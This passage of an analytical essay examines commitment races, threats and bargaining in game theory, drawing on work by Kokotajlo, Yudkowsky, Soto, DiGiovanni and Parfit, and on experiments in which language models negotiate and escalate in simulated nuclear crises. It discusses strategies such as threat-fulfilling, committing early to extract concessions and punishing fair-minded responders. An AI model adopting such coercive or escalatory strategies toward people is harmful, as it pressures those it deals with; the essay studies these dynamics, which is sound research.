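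The two Granite models that always swerved had the highest scores, at 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100, while another Granite model that swerved less often scored 69.6. Swerving is the better choice when enough of the other players go straight and a crash is bad enough, and the players had no way to commit beforehand, so these scores don't show that conceding is wise in general. Across all five games in the experiment, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

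Bargaining experiments give no clearer evidence that stronger models hold out for more. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that stronger models did not negotiate better.

Models can also lose by misusing what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. The researchers varied who received a ranked list of the other side's priorities and ran 100 negotiations under each condition. They scored each deal for each player from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that player's ideal contract).

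| Who has the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The informed seller did slightly worse than the uninformed one, but a drop that small could be due to chance. The buyer's gain is harder to attribute to chance. Sellers identified what the buyer wanted and then tended to offer it without getting enough in return. They gave value away on their own, unlike Column, which loses because Row exploits its sensible replies. The final price also followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price, so an early offer had some influence even though it wasn't binding.

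Models were far less accommodating toward threats in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival powers through 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models responded to threats with counter-escalation more often than with compliance, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. When both sides had a reputation for doing what they said, conflict sped up. A narrow consequentialist would have backed down from some credible threats, so these models behaved more like Kokotajlo at his board game. But each side chose its action without seeing the other's, and a model could announce one thing and do another, so the threats were not commitments in the strict sense.

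None of these experiments varies only whether the model can see a commitment, so none shows whether stronger models give way more readily to one they can see. The demand game that Poulsen and Roos ran in Copenhagen could be adapted to test this. A language model would make the second demand with or without seeing the first, and the first player would either know which or not. If models behave like narrow consequentialists, they should earn the least when they see the first demand and the first player knows they will. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models would show whether greater ability increases or reduces the loss.

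## Should an agent commit before it thinks?

Even if Column loses by openly learning of a commitment, Column may be unwise to commit as soon as it can, because a hasty commitment may be a bad one. According to Kokotajlo, the longer an agent thinks and learns before committing, the better its commitment is likely to be, but the more likely it is to discover that someone else has committed first. A narrow consequentialist that discovers this will give way.

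An invented example illustrates the tradeoff between committing now and waiting. An agent that commits now has a 60% chance of making a good commitment, and waiting raises that to 90%. A good commitment is worth 8 and a bad one 0. If the agent waits and finds that the other side has already committed, it has to adapt and gets 2.

- Committing now is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 if the other side hasn't committed first, and 2 if it has. If q is the chance that it has, waiting is worth 7.2 − 5.2q on average.

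Committing now is better once q exceeds 2.4/5.2, or about 0.46. This threshold depends on how much thinking improves the chance of a good commitment and on how much adapting is worth. If waiting raised that chance only to 70%, the threshold would fall to 0.22. If adapting were worth 4 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 0.75, so an agent that does better when adapting to others' commitments has less reason to hurry.

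### How fear spreads

The other side faces the same choice, so q depends on what that side expects the first agent to do. The table shows an agent's payoff in each case, assuming for now that two early commitments don't clash.

| | Other side waits | Other side commits now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 7.2 | 2 |
| Agent commits now | 4.8 | 4.8 |

In one equilibrium both players wait and get 7.2 each, and in another both commit now and get 4.8 each. Both prefer the first, but they can end up in the second if each fears the other will commit now. Suppose Row would rather wait but is fairly sure that Column expects Row to rush. Row then expects Column to commit now, so Row does too. If Column reasons the same way, both commit now although both wanted to wait, and their fears about each other prove correct.

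In a large group, a minority who commit before thinking can lead everyone else to do the same. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and their chances of making a good commitment after thinking are spread evenly between 80% and 100%. Suppose also that 40% of them are impulsive and always commit at once. The risk of meeting an agent who commits at once is then high enough that those who would gain least by thinking, another 10% of the group, also do better to commit at once. This raises the risk to 50%, which brings the share who commit at once to 85%. At that point, nobody gains by waiting. If only 35% were impulsive, none of the others would join them.

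The danger of a clash, however, is a reason to wait. If two early commitments lock both sides into a conflict in which each loses more than 2.8, waiting is better no matter how likely the other side is to commit early. But the danger deters only agents that have foreseen it, and an agent in a hurry may not have thought that far ahead.

### Racing one step at a time

In the example so far, an agent that is sure the other side will wait has no reason to hurry. Kokotajlo compares commitment races to a less forgiving situation, the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. In a version with 100 turns, whoever stops on turn n gets n + 1 dollars and the other player gets n − 1. If nobody stops, each gets $100.

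On the last turn, the player moving gets $101 for stopping and $100 for passing, so they stop. The other player foresees this and stops on turn 99 to get $100 instead of $99. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player stops immediately and gets $2, and the second gets nothing.

A commitment race can unravel in the same way if committing first brings an advantage. Suppose the agents have four days to think. A well-judged commitment is worth 10 to an agent that commits before the other, and 8 to each if they commit on the same day. An agent that finds the other has already committed gets 2.

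| Day | Chance of a good commitment | Both commit that day | First to commit, on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4.8 each | 6 |
| 2 | 70% | 5.6 each | 7 |
| 3 | 80% | 6.4 each | 8 |
| 4 | 90% | 7.2 each | 9 |

If both plan to commit on day 4, each can raise its payoff from 7.2 to 8 by moving to day 3. Once both have moved to day 3, each can gain by moving to day 2, and then to day 1. The only equilibrium is for both to commit on day 1 and get 4.8. Neither would move straight from day 4 to day 1, because being first on day 1 is worth only 6, less than 7.2.

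*The Commitment Races problem* considers the objection that an AI gullible enough to accept this kind of argument would also fall for many other silly reasons to act before it's too late, and so couldn't hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. The four-day example supports that caution, since neither agent in it makes a mistake; each does the best it can given what the other is doing.

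### Choosing a policy in the dark

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski calls this kind of contest "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An updateless agent, which chooses its policy using its prior, wants to set the rules that others react to, but it also wants to know how they will react. It can have both when it faces an agent that simply adapts. When two updateless agents meet, each tries to settle its policy before taking account of the other's. Demski compares this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking.

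Moving the decision earlier also makes it harder. A driver in Chicken has two actions, four policies for reacting to the other driver's action, 16 for reacting to the other driver's choice among those four policies, and 65,536 for reacting to a choice among those 16. An agent that tries to commit before the other by choosing at a higher level must therefore compare more options in less time.

Demski points out that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later. So an agent could commit at once to thinking for longer. But to choose that option for good reasons, it has to recognise how poor its early beliefs are. Demski notes that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs.

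A commitment to decide later also does not protect the agent while it thinks. If it still adapts to whatever it learns in the meantime, it has only chosen to wait, and it runs the same risk q as before. To be safe, it would also have to keep itself from learning about others' commitments or from reacting to them.

### The price of lost flexibility

One reader objected to Kokotajlo that committing is a major sacrifice because it gives up future options. People can break an oath if they have to, so an agent that could bind itself should be far more reluctant to do so than people are to swear an oath. The reader saw the contest as one of knowledge and thought the agent best at predicting consequences should win.

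Kokotajlo replied that the trade-off already includes this loss. In the first example, it is the 2.4 points by which a hasty commitment falls short of a considered one. If the loss is larger, an agent should tolerate more risk before it rushes, but it still has reason to rush when the risk exceeds that level. Kokotajlo also denied that knowledge always brings power, since a well-informed agent that backs down can lose to an ignorant one that has committed.

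Even so, Kokotajlo is wary of commitments in practice. After first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

An agent can also have good reasons to commit early that don't involve fear. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out, just as a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it is struck.

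Forethought's main example is a race between the United States and China in which AI gives one of them a decisive advantage. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1, and that each tenfold increase matters equally to them. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. But once it is clear who will win, the winner has no reason to share.

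In this case, both sides want a bargain that learning more would destroy, so both have a reason to agree to it first. The two powers also choose the terms together, so they avoid making incompatible commitments. But Forethought acknowledges that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because whichever side pulled ahead would be tempted to break it. It also acknowledges that acting early leaves less time for reflection.

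### Conditions and exceptions

Conditional commitments might let an agent act early without tying itself to a foolish plan. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a theory of such commitments that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to cooperate if the other makes the same commitment, and to defect otherwise. With the payoffs from Wei Dai's tournament, both then get 5. A player who withdrew the commitment would face a defecting opponent and get at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but the players have to reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical.

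The same device can work in Chicken. Each driver commits to swerve if the other makes the same commitment, and to go straight otherwise, so both swerve and get 3. But the drivers also have to decide what to do if the other has already thrown out the steering wheel. If they commit to going straight even then, they crash. If they commit to swerving in that case, a driver can get 4 by throwing out the wheel first, so each again has a reason to commit before the other.

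Kokotajlo gave a similar answer to a reader who thought conditions would solve the problem. Working out the right exceptions takes a lot of thought, and an agent may not find them all for a very long time. While thinking, it may also realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it commits to. A narrow consequentialist will then add an exception for that opponent, which amounts to giving in. So choosing conditions can expose an agent in the same way as any other reasoning about its opponents.

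An agent could word the exceptions to its commitment broadly enough to cover commitments by others that it hasn't thought of yet. This would save some thinking, but the agent would still have to choose between resisting and yielding when it met one. Opponents who can predict that choice can exploit it in advance.

### Changing a commitment after learning more

An agent could also commit early and revise the commitment later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) develops this idea for agents that commit before they have thought of some important possibilities.

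In the main example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first and can perfectly predict her policy. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver goes straight, and −10 if they crash. At first, she knows only about sane drivers, who respond to her policy in their own interest. She commits to going straight whatever happens, because a sane driver will foresee this and swerve.

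Then she sees the other car coming straight at her. It occurs to her for the first time that some drivers may be crazy and go straight regardless of her policy. If she keeps her commitment, she will crash.

An open-minded Alice works out what probability, p, she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, then follows the policy that would have looked best with that prior. Always going straight would have been worth −10p, and swerving for anyone who goes straight would have been worth −1, so she swerves if p is more than 10%. An ordinary best-responder would take the oncoming car as given and swerve whatever p was.

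This makes Alice harder to bully than a best-responder, but she can still be bullied. If p is above 10%, a sane driver can go straight to make her think of crazy drivers, and she will swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* also describes a version of Alice that refuses to revise her policy when doing so would make her exploitable, but that version crashes into every crazy driver. The post favours the exploitable version because an Alice who had always known about crazy drivers would also have chosen to swerve.

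Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again, because if agents revise their priors when they meet strange behaviour, others have a reason to commit early to strange behaviour that will change those priors in their favour. The reply was that others gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. Kokotajlo found it plausible that an agent's prior is harder to influence than its other beliefs, but wanted to see how much of the problem this would solve. In Alice's game, showing her that this driver won't swerve makes her give way only if she also thinks that crazy drivers were common enough to plan for.

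### Waiting to look

Committing early helps an agent only if the other side will see or predict the commitment before making its own. Kokotajlo expects agents that can read each other's thoughts to face constant pressure to commit instead of thinking for longer. Agents without that ability may have much more time to think before they need to commit.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) builds on this point. The post is about artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AI systems far more capable than any human, that bargain by simulating each other from a distance. Its author saw no reason for them to rush. Such an agent only has to make its commitment before it simulates the other side, and before it has done so much thinking that nobody else has enough computing power to simulate it and read the result.

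If both sides follow this advice, they commit without seeing each other's choice, so their demands may be incompatible. The author proposed a rule that would limit the damage. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to two punishments:

1. It destroys whatever the other side takes above 49%.
2. It destroys a further half a percentage point of the other side's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%.

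The sides start with 50% each, and the first punishment reduces both to 49%. Each is now 2 points short of its demand, so the second punishment takes another point from each. This leaves them further short, so the punishment continues until both end up with 47%.

The loss is small because the demands were nearly compatible. If both sides use the same rule and demand the same share, each gets 3 points less than half for every point it demands above half. With demands of 60%, they would get 20% each, and with demands of 67% they would get nothing. The second punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, a side that demanded 70% would still get 49% if the other side resisted, so it would have nothing to lose by trying.

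The post assumes that superintelligent agents would make compatible demands because they would understand each other's biases. This is hard to reconcile with the advice not to look. To choose a compatible demand, each agent needs a fairly good idea of what the other will ask for, and once it has that, it may already be adapting to the other's demand. On 13 April, the day after publishing the post, the author added a warning that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to reach it. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

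Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The plan depends on agents refusing to yield to "rocks with ultimatums", meaning agents that have made themselves as unable to negotiate as a rock. But an agent could gain by yielding only to rocks that made their ultimatums before realising it would make this exception. Yielding to such a rock is better than fighting it, and can't encourage others to become rocks to exploit the exception, because the exception excludes anyone who already knows about it.

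If careful agents all add this exception, they reward opponents for not having thought. In the demand game with a pie of 10, someone who commits to 9 without considering how others will respond gets 9, while someone who demands 9 because they have worked out that it will succeed gets nothing. The author concluded that the commitment race might therefore return. That left only the proposal's rule for punishing excessive demands, which could still keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

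A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* thought that agents could deter people from creating rocks by refusing them, since a refusal punishes whoever decided to create the rock. If unfair bargainers often turned themselves into rocks and hid the fact, others would come to suspect every rock and refuse them all, and the trick would stop working. The post's author thought this might be a better account than the original, but was less certain that the races would end fairly. Deterrence requires that the people who create rocks can foresee the refusal, even if they are much simpler than the agent that refuses. The author first thought this impossible, then suggested that a complex mind might make its decisions using parts simple enough for them to imagine.

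## Can an agent be too clever to be threatened?

A threat that fails hurts whoever made it, so nobody gains by threatening an agent they know will refuse. If Column were clever enough to see this, it could adopt a policy of never giving in, and might then never have to act on it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit worked out a version of this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone who says "I'll do X unless you do Y" is making a threat if doing X would be worse for both of them, and giving a warning if it would be worse only for the listener. A bank that says it will repossess the house of anyone who stops paying the mortgage is giving a warning, because it would rather have the house than nothing. A borrower who ignores the warning and stops paying will lose the house.

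Parfit imagines people who can't deceive one another about what they are disposed to do, and who never do anything they believe will be worse for themselves. Someone in this group could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who carries out every threat even when that is costly. The others would believe the threats and give in, since refusing would be worse for them. The threat-fulfiller could then take the largest share of any joint project, or even enslave the others. Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, who never gives in. A threat-fulfiller who could see this would leave the threat-ignorer alone, because carrying out a threat would hurt them both.

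In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and becomes a threat-fulfiller, so the other has to work for them. The victim can't escape by killing the owner, because the bomb will go off unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. But the victim can become a threat-ignorer. The owner sees the change and stops making threats, and the slavery ends.

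One day, the owner forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim refuses, and the explosion kills them both.

Parfit concludes that the victim was rational to become a threat-ignorer, because the gain was large and the risk small, but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut. The belief that it is always rational to ignore threats can be useful without being true.

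The escape also works only because, as Parfit briefly mentions, the bomb's owner foolishly failed to threaten in advance to ignore any such change in the victim. If the owner had been bound to keep making threats regardless, the victim would have gained nothing by changing. So even a policy of refusal may work only if the victim adopts it before the threatener makes such a commitment.

### When the threat has already arrived

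Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed *functional decision theory*, under which refusing to pay can be rational even after a blackmailer has approached the agent. An agent that follows the theory asks what would happen if the theory recommended each option. If it recommended paying, blackmailers would target its followers, so it recommends refusing.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), finds the advice to refuse blackmail insane. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face a similar choice again. Schwarz grants that known refusers attract less blackmail, but this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

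Even before any threat is made, the best policy depends on how often blackmailers mistakenly threaten people who would refuse. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and blackmailers always target people who would pay. If they demand $1, refusing is better only if they threaten fewer than one refuser in 100,000. If they demand $50,000, refusing is better as long as they threaten fewer than half of refusers. Refusing therefore makes much more sense against large demands than against small ones.

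Schwarz adds that an agent can get the same protection without a new decision theory. Someone proud or vengeful enough would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than pay. Refusing is then their best response, and a blackmailer who knows this will not threaten them.

### Refusing some of the time

Refusing every unfair demand works badly when two agents disagree slightly about what is fair. In the demand game with a pie of 10, suppose one player thinks its fair share is 5 and the other thinks its own is 5.01. If neither will accept less, they both get nothing. But if a player accepts every demand, the other has a reason to demand 9.

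Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), suggests a rule that avoids both problems. A responder that considers 5 fair should accept any demand up to 5, and a larger demand, d, with a probability just under 5/d. The table uses (5/d)^1.01 for this probability.

| Demand | Chance that the responder accepts | Demander expects | Responder expects | Responder would get by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
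| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 1 |

If the probability were exactly 5/d, the demander would average d × 5/d = 5 for any d. Because the probability is slightly lower, demanding more than 5 yields slightly less than 5 on average. Demanding less than 5 also yields less, since the demander gets only what it asks for. A demander that knows the rule therefore does best by asking for 5.

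The responder pays for this protection when someone makes a larger demand anyway. Compared with always accepting, it gives up 0.67 on average against a demand of 6 and 0.45 against a demand of 9. Its refusals cost the demander more than that, 1.01 and 4.03 respectively. (People in laboratories are harsher. In figures that Yudkowsky cites, they accept a demand of 9 only a fifth of the time.)

The rule doesn't change if the demander is already committed. If a robot accepts nothing less than 9, Yudkowsky would give in at most 55% of the time, because otherwise people could get 9 by building such robots. This applies only if somebody designed the robot. A farmer shouldn't turn down grain just because the field yielded an unfairly small amount. So the responder has to tell designed stubbornness from natural stubbornness, as Column had to with the formerly smart madman.

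The same idea extends to other threats. If the threatener gains g when the threat works and loses l when it fails, both compared with a fair deal, the victim should give in with a probability just under l/(g + l). This is the same threshold that determines when a blindfold deters a threat. A victim that knows nothing about g and l must refuse every time to be sure of not rewarding the threat.

In Chicken, suppose the drivers can arrange for both to swerve, and Column regards the resulting 3 each as fair. If Row throws out the steering wheel instead, Column swerves just under three-quarters of the time. Row then averages just under 3, so it gains nothing from the threat. Column averages about 0.75, compared with the 1 it would get by always swerving. If a crash were worth minus 10, Column would swerve about 93% of the time and average about 0.21, while an agent that ignored threats would get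 minus 10.

Like the blindfold, though, this policy deters Row only if Row expects Column to stick to it. Updateless agents are one attempt to solve this problem. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has formally derived the random-refusal rule from a theory of rational choice.

### Opponents who don't adjust

The rule deters only opponents that take the responder's policy into account. Anthony DiGiovanni makes this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), arguing that a policy of refusing unfair demands solves the bargaining problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the opponent best-responds to it. Since the responder has itself chosen not to best-respond, to avoid exploitation, it can't be confident that its opponent will. The opponent may have decided in advance to demand 9, hoping to meet someone who yields.

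How much this matters depends on how common such opponents are. Suppose some opponents are stubborn and demand 9 from everyone, while the rest adjust, demanding 5 from responders that follow the rule and 9 from those that always yield. A responder that always yields gets 1 every time. A responder that follows the rule gets 5 from opponents that adjust and 0.55 from stubborn ones, so it does better on average unless more than about 90% of opponents are stubborn.

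In Chicken with a crash payoff of −10, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 72%. Fewer than about 15% of the other drivers must be stubborn for a driver who ignores threats to do better than one who always yields. Refusing at random is therefore much safer than refusing every time.

These figures assume that the opponents that adjust can tell which policy they are facing. If they can't, softer responders expose the others to higher demands. In Yudkowsky's example, responders accept a demand of 7 with 70% probability, so it is worth 4.90 to the demander. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it with 90% probability instead, demanding 7 from everyone yields more than demanding 5. Under the rule in the table, a demand of 9 becomes worthwhile if as few as one responder in a hundred accepts everything.

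A harsher rule protects responders better. If responders accept with probability (5/d)², a demand of 9 succeeds only 31% of the time, and it isn't worth making unless more than a third of responders always yield. But the harsher rule also leaves responders with less when they face a demand of 6, an average of 2.78 compared with 3.33 under the milder rule.

### Punishing the rule

An opponent can also threaten to punish an agent for following the rule. Martín Soto, in a reply to Yudkowsky, described a player that checks its opponent's idea of fairness and punishes the opponent according to how far that idea is from the player's own. For example, a player could demand 9 from anyone who always yields and all 10 from anyone who follows the rule. A responder facing this player gets 1 by abandoning the rule and nothing by keeping it.

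Punishers also lose very little. Against the rule in the table, demanding all 10 yields 4.97 on average, only about 0.03 less than demanding 5. The rule reduces a greedy demander's payoff only slightly, whether the demand is an honest mistake or a punishment. Under the harsher rule, demanding 10 would yield only 2.5.

Schwarz raises a similar objection to functional decision theory. If someone set out to give only bad options to agents that follow the theory, an engineer would be wise not to build such an agent.

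Soto finds it unclear which side has the better case. The responder and the punisher are each trying to shape the other's incentives. Each policy succeeds if the other side gives way, and both sides lose if neither does. The two are back in a game of Chicken, with policies in place of moves, and the responder is no better placed than Parfit's victim would have been if the bomb's owner had planned ahead.

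### When both sides mean to be fair

The rule can cause losses even when neither player is trying to exploit the other. Suppose one player sincerely believes it is due 6, and the other, who considers 5 fair, accepts with probability 5/6. One deal in six fails, so together they lose an average of 1.67 of the 10. The first player averages 5 and the second averages 3.33. If they had agreed on either view of what is fair, they would have lost nothing.

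Missing information can cause such disagreements. Yudkowsky describes a used car that is worth $5,000 to its seller and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. An even split of the $3,000 gain gives a price of $6,500. But if the seller thinks the car is worth $9,000 to the buyer, the seller asks for $7,000 as an even split. The buyer sees the seller taking $2,000 of the gain instead of $1,500, and accepts with a probability just under 75%. More than a quarter of such sales would fall through, although both sides wanted only a fair price. A buyer who raised their idea of a fair price after each failure would save some sales, but would also reward sellers for exaggerating.

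Players can do better if they can throw away part of the pie. In an earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair bargain as long as the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. The two players above could settle on 4.9 for the one who asked for 6 and 3.9 for the other, leaving 1.2 unclaimed. The first player gains nothing by asking for more than 5, and the second gets more than the 3.33 it averages by refusing at random. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops the idea formally by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

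Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful variant in which each player gets exactly what the other considers that player's fair share, which here would be 5 and 4. But the first player would then get 5 however much it claimed, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal warned that a slightly spiteful player would use this freedom to leave the other as little as possible. A small penalty for greed prevents this but wastes a little more.

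DiGiovanni doubts that every agent would agree to a procedure like Yudkowsky's. Suppose an AI called Clippy expects another, called Friendly, to back down rather than fight. If both adopt a procedure that limits the harm from disagreement, Friendly has less to fear and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure.

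Disagreement is most dangerous when each side commits before it can check what the other has done. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource and discover too late that the demands clash. The agenda is about *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, the two AIs could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

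Neither AI would have to accept the other's idea of fairness or reduce its own demand. But both might demand more if a clash would do them less harm, which was Clippy's worry about Friendly. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands.

### Would clever agents stop competing?

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that, past some minimum level of intelligence, each AI system would adopt a policy that gives its opponent no reason to try to out-think it, so superintelligent systems wouldn't compete to be one step more sophisticated than each other. If an opponent still tried, Yudkowsky would refuse any offer below 9, no matter how sophisticated the opponent was.

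Yudkowsky had earlier told Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. An opponent gains nothing by committing sooner against an agent that follows the random-refusal rule.

Soto accepted that superintelligent systems could behave like this, but saw no reason to think that most would. The principle that nobody should gain by out-thinking the other side is itself an idea of fairness that some agents may not share. An AI that initially believed most others would simulate it and best-respond would have good reason to be stubborn. An agent that refuses to give in to a stubborn one also still loses, even though the stubborn one loses too.

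More intelligence may not help much if everyone has it. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto points out that as a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a slightly larger share for themselves. Soto thinks it would take a further argument to show that the improvement in cooperation is the larger effect.

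DiGiovanni shares many of these doubts but still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Greedy demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer agents will accept them.

Kokotajlo agreed with most of what Yudkowsky said about rational agents. But narrow consequentialists would always accept 1 when another agent demands 9, and Kokotajlo worries that early AI systems may reason this way. Experts' standard accounts of rationality recommend best-responding, so developers might build it in, or a system might pick it up from its surroundings. Best-responding also works well for an agent acting alone, and in many situations with other agents. By the time such a system could change itself into something better, it might already be caught in a commitment race.

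DiGiovanni similarly warns that AI systems may enter high-stakes bargaining before they are very good at it. There is little evidence about how well they would bargain. The language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never chose accommodation, so giving in too easily may not be their main weakness. But DiGiovanni reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

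Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could protect itself by weighing consequences as usual but rejecting any plan that would let someone exploit it. DiGiovanni replied that other agents might adopt equally firm constraints against compromising. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, so an agent that never gives in to threats is safe from exploitation, though others might still do terrible things to it. DiGiovanni agreed, and added that an opponent who harms itself by carrying out a threat isn't necessarily stupid, because it may have committed to the threat when doing so looked beneficial.

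Wei Dai is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory, having made little progress on the problem since 2009. Wei Dai also noted that people often give in to threats, and that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better at resisting. Kokotajlo replied that human societies mostly cope. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it by punishing kidnappers. In that case, the protection comes from a third party rather than from any policy the potential victims follow.

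An agent without such a protector has to rely on what others expect it to do. In the 9-and-1 game, the AI foresaw that the human would write 9, so it wrote 1. Its predictions were already perfect, so better ones couldn't have helped. Suppose instead that it followed the random-refusal rule and wrote 1 only 55% of the time when it foresaw a 9. A human who knew this would expect 4.97 from writing 9 and 5 from writing 5, so they would have no reason to ask for more than half. The AI would get its 5 because the human could predict how it would play. If the human instead believed that the AI always best-responds, they would write 9, and the AI's average would fall to 0.55.

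## Can an agent learn freely and still not be exploited?

An agent that follows the random-refusal rule can read the other side's demand without weakening its own position, because it decided how to respond before reading it. An updateless agent treats everything it learns this way. It follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even when new information makes another action look better.

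Suppose Column is an updateless driver who can see whether Row still has a steering wheel. As far as Column knows, Row may be stubborn and throw out the wheel whatever Column's policy is, or Row may be able to predict Column's policy and respond in its own interest.

| Column's policy | Column gets from a stubborn Row | Column gets from a Row that adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve if the wheel is gone | 1 | 1 |
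| Go straight whatever Row does | 0 | 4 |

If Column thinks that 30% of Rows are stubborn, always going straight is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, so Column adopts that policy. If it then sees Row's wheel fly out of the window, it expects to crash but still goes straight. It accepts this crash because the same policy makes most Rows swerve.

Always going straight is the better policy as long as fewer than three-quarters of Rows are stubborn. If a crash were worth minus 10, the limit would be about 21%, and a Column that estimated the share at 30% would swerve. So an updateless agent doesn't necessarily ignore threats. It also uses information when doing so is safe. If a coin toss steers the oncoming car, an updateless driver's policy has no effect on how the coin lands, so the driver looks at the coin and responds, averaging 2.5 instead of 2.

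Updatelessness therefore restores much of the guarantee in Good's theorem. The agent can adopt a policy of ignoring a piece of information, so if the others respond only to its policy, its best policy with the information must be at least as good as its best policy without it.

In Osborne's game, for example, Player 2 lost 1.7 by openly learning the state, because Player 1 knew she would no longer play left. If she could stick to a policy of playing left just over half the time, Player 1 would still choose bottom, and Player 2 could use what she had learned the rest of the time. She would average almost 2.5, compared with 2 under ignorance.

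Yudkowsky has claimed that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything. He allows one exception, for a perverse opponent that punishes the agent specifically for having learned something and itself loses by doing so.

### Which information to act on

Yudkowsky was responding to Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, and Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely learn anything. But the agent still has to decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. Using more information lets it adapt to more situations, but also gives others more ways to manipulate it.

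Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't let an agent benefit from information without being open to exploitation. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can influence it by choosing what they let the agent learn. If it doesn't, the agent is still acting on its prior and has gained nothing from the information.

Suppose Column plans to study each Row's past before deciding how to respond to a missing wheel. It will swerve for drivers who have always been stubborn and crash into those who became stubborn to exploit it. A Row that foresees this has a reason to build a history of stubbornness. If Column instead ignores everything it learns about Row, it has only its original guess that 30% of Rows are stubborn.

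If Column guesses wrong about how many Rows are stubborn, it will choose a bad policy. Suppose a crash is worth minus 10 and Column thinks that only 10% of Rows are stubborn. Always going straight then seems to be worth 2.6 on average. If half of all Rows are in fact stubborn, it is worth minus 3, and Column would have done better to swerve, which is worth 1. An ordinary learner would change its behaviour after a few crashes, but a Column that fixed its policy from the start would keep going straight.

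Column could choose a policy that lets it learn how common stubborn drivers are. This would be fairly safe if no single Row could affect Column's estimate much. But a group of Rows, or one that Column meets repeatedly, could crash a few times to teach Column to swerve, as Bully does. Column also has to judge from its prior whether to allow for that.

Two updateless drivers can also have incompatible priors. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will adjust, both adopt a policy of always going straight. They crash just as the two blindfolded drivers did, even though each can see the other clearly. Soto knows of no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would end up with beliefs that prevent this.

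The same difficulty affects what an agent works out by reasoning. Soto illustrates it with counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if it expects the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying just loses $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

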